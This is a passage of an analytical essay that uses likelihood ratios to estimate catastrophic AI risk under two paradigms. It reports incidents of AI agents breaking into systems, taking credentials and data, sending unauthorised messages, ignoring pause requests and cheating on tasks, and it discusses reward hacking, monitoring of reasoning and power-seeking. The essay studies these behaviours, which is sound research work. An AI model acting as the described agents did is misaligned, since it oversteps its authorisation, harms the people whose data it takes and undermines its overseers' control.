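We would expect these results if people can correct faults easily. But we might also see them if the alignment premise is true, because all ten faults already had tests that could measure them. A system that learns to avoid only the lies its trainers would detect, which is Carlsmith's harder case, could score well too. Chen and colleagues distinguish their task from problems in which flawed human judgement could let errors pass unnoticed. Anthropic also didn't check whether the improvements would survive a lot of further reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is when cheating increased in OpenAI's model. The research agents themselves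 tried to cheat in 2.4% of about 1,600 runs.

Suppose results this good had an 80% chance if the premise is false and a 60% chance if it is true. The likelihood ratio is then 0.75. Multiplying it by the ratios for the break-in (2) and the monitoring result (1.2) gives 1.8, which raises the probability of the alignment premise from 40% to 55% and A's risk to 10.8%.

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the findings are independent, both when the premise is true and when it is false. The break-in and the monitoring result both involve models that OpenAI trained in the same year, so they may share a cause, and the combined ratio may be too high. The reports by OpenAI, METR and Greenblatt describe the same break-in, so they should count as one finding. An estimator who collects only alarming incidents will keep finding ratios above 1, so she should decide what kinds of evidence to include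 before she starts looking.

### Why the trillion-dollar threshold is separate

The break-in gives much less information about the harm premise. The agents obtained credentials and some private data, but neither OpenAI nor METR reports damage anywhere near a trillion dollars.

The probability of great harm is also conditional on the alignment premise. If alignment is hard, either great harm follows or people prevent it. To update the probability, the estimator has to ask whether the break-in would be likelier in the first case than in the second. If it is equally likely in both, the probability of harm stays at 65%, even though the probability of the alignment premise has risen to 57%.

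People's reactions are more relevant. A team at OpenAI noticed unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't know how significant this smaller warning was, and testing resumed shortly before the break-in. OpenAI responded strongly to the break-in, which it called a "warning shot", by pausing some training and keeping its largest planned training run on hold. This evidence is about people, so if the same companies would build both A and B, it applies to B almost as much as to A.

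The break-in is also some evidence about disempowerment, since Carlsmith thinks copies of an AI system might coordinate better than groups of people. METR found agents dividing up work, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. But OpenAI saw agents obstruct one another and ignore requests to pause.

Seeking some power is still very different from seeking control of the world. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that no known case of an AI learning the wrong goal comes close to what the argument for catastrophe needs. He adds that many of these cases involve very simple systems, whereas language models understand a good deal about morality. When he told GPT-4o to imagine that its only aim was to cure cancer quickly, it refused to give everyone tumours for research.

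The break-in makes moral understanding less reassuring, because some agents recognised that an action was unauthorised and took it anyway. It doesn't address his point about scale, since the agents were trying to pass a test.

### Does the evidence apply to other paradigms?

In the table, the break-in has an assumed likelihood ratio of 2 for A's alignment premise, which puts A's risk at 11.3%. The ratio for B varies by row. In the middle row, the logarithm of B's ratio is half that of A's, so the break-in has half as much weight for B.

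| Likelihood ratio for B | B's alignment premise | Risk under B | Difference | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 2.85% | 8.4 points | 3.96 |
| 1.41 | 38% | 3.6% | 7.7 points | 3.15 |
| 2 | 46% | 4.4% | 6.9 points | 2.58 |

Before the update, the difference in risk was 5.05 percentage points and the risk ratio was 2.77. The difference grows even if the evidence applies equally to both paradigms, because A's other premises are more probable, so each percentage point added to the alignment premise raises A's risk more than B's. The risk ratio falls slightly in that case, because doubling the odds raises B's 30% by a larger factor than A's 40%.

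Evidence from existing systems can be expected to apply to a new paradigm partly because the new paradigm would probably keep much of the old one. In his 2026 essay *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander arranges AI methods in a family tree that runs from the neural networks of the 1950s through modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, to the transformer, the 2017 design behind language models, and then to chatbots and written reasoning. He thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks, because the brain is one, and will probably use deep learning. Even Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic about language models, thinks the first AGI may come from within deep learning.

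Alexander's argument is about when AGI will arrive, and he doesn't claim that evidence about safety carries over. But we could use his tree to judge whether it does, by asking where on it each fault began. Reward hacking is older than language models, as the boat-racing system shows, so evidence about it probably applies to most systems that learn from rewards, but much less to hand-written rules. Written reasoning is a recent addition, and findings about how easily people can monitor it have little bearing on a system that doesn't reason in words.

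Evidence may not transfer even to A's later versions. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped transformers, which run the same layers of a network repeatedly. Several safety experts worried mainly that other companies would extend the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning.

Byrnes expects less to carry over from existing systems. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he predicts that superintelligence will come from "a very different AI paradigm". He estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance see language models as on a smooth path to superintelligence. He says many of them accept, when asked, that methods might change, but answer other questions as if no change were coming.

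Byrnes and Alexander could agree about how AI paradigms are related and still disagree about safety. Byrnes thinks today's language models are fairly trustworthy because they learn to imitate human writing, and that brain-like AGI would lack this. If so, encouraging results from language models would apply less well to brain-like AGI than discouraging results about learning from rewards. *Will LLM alignment scale to general AI alignment?* (2025) discusses a case where this matters. Anthropic had found that steps to reduce reward hacking in language models also reduced deception and sabotage. An OpenAI researcher took this as serious evidence that alignment is solvable. The post calls the result hopeful but draws a less optimistic conclusion.

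Suppose B's programs also learn from rewards, so the break-in has a ratio of 2 for both paradigms, but Anthropic's study, with its ratio of 0.75, applies only to A. The probability of A's alignment premise becomes 50% and A's risk becomes 9.9%, while B's risk becomes 4.4%. The difference is 5.5 points, slightly more than before, but the risk ratio has fallen from 2.77 to 2.25 because the evidence raised B's risk by a larger proportion than A's.

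### Known faults and unbuilt systems

People have run language models on an enormous number of tasks and published many of the models' faults, but nobody has built an APS system using B. B couldn't have had any incidents, so its lack of incidents has a likelihood ratio of 1 and shouldn't change its figures. An estimator who treated it like a year without incidents for A would wrongly lower the probability of B's alignment premise from 30% to 20% and B's risk to 1.9%. A would seem six times as dangerous as B after the break-in.

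B's figures should also allow for faults that people would discover only by building it. In the worked example, undiscovered alignment faults couldn't reverse the ranking by themselves, because even an alignment figure of 100% would give B a risk of only 9.5%, compared with A's 11.3%. But if specialised programs also turned out to form APS systems easily, raising B's incentives figure to 80%, B would be riskier than A with an alignment figure above 74%.

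Developers can also work on the faults they know about. OpenAI now says it rewards models for recognising broken tasks and stopping safely, and it has extended its monitoring to more of its training and tests. B's developers would start with less practice. Alexander expects a new paradigm to take over when language models stop improving, and to grow quickly because companies already have the computing power. He thinks there is a 25% chance that an advance as important as the transformer will arrive within about three years. If he is right, there may be little time to study weak versions of B before companies build powerful ones. Researchers could build small prototypes now and give them the same tests as language models of similar ability, including tasks with no honest solution.
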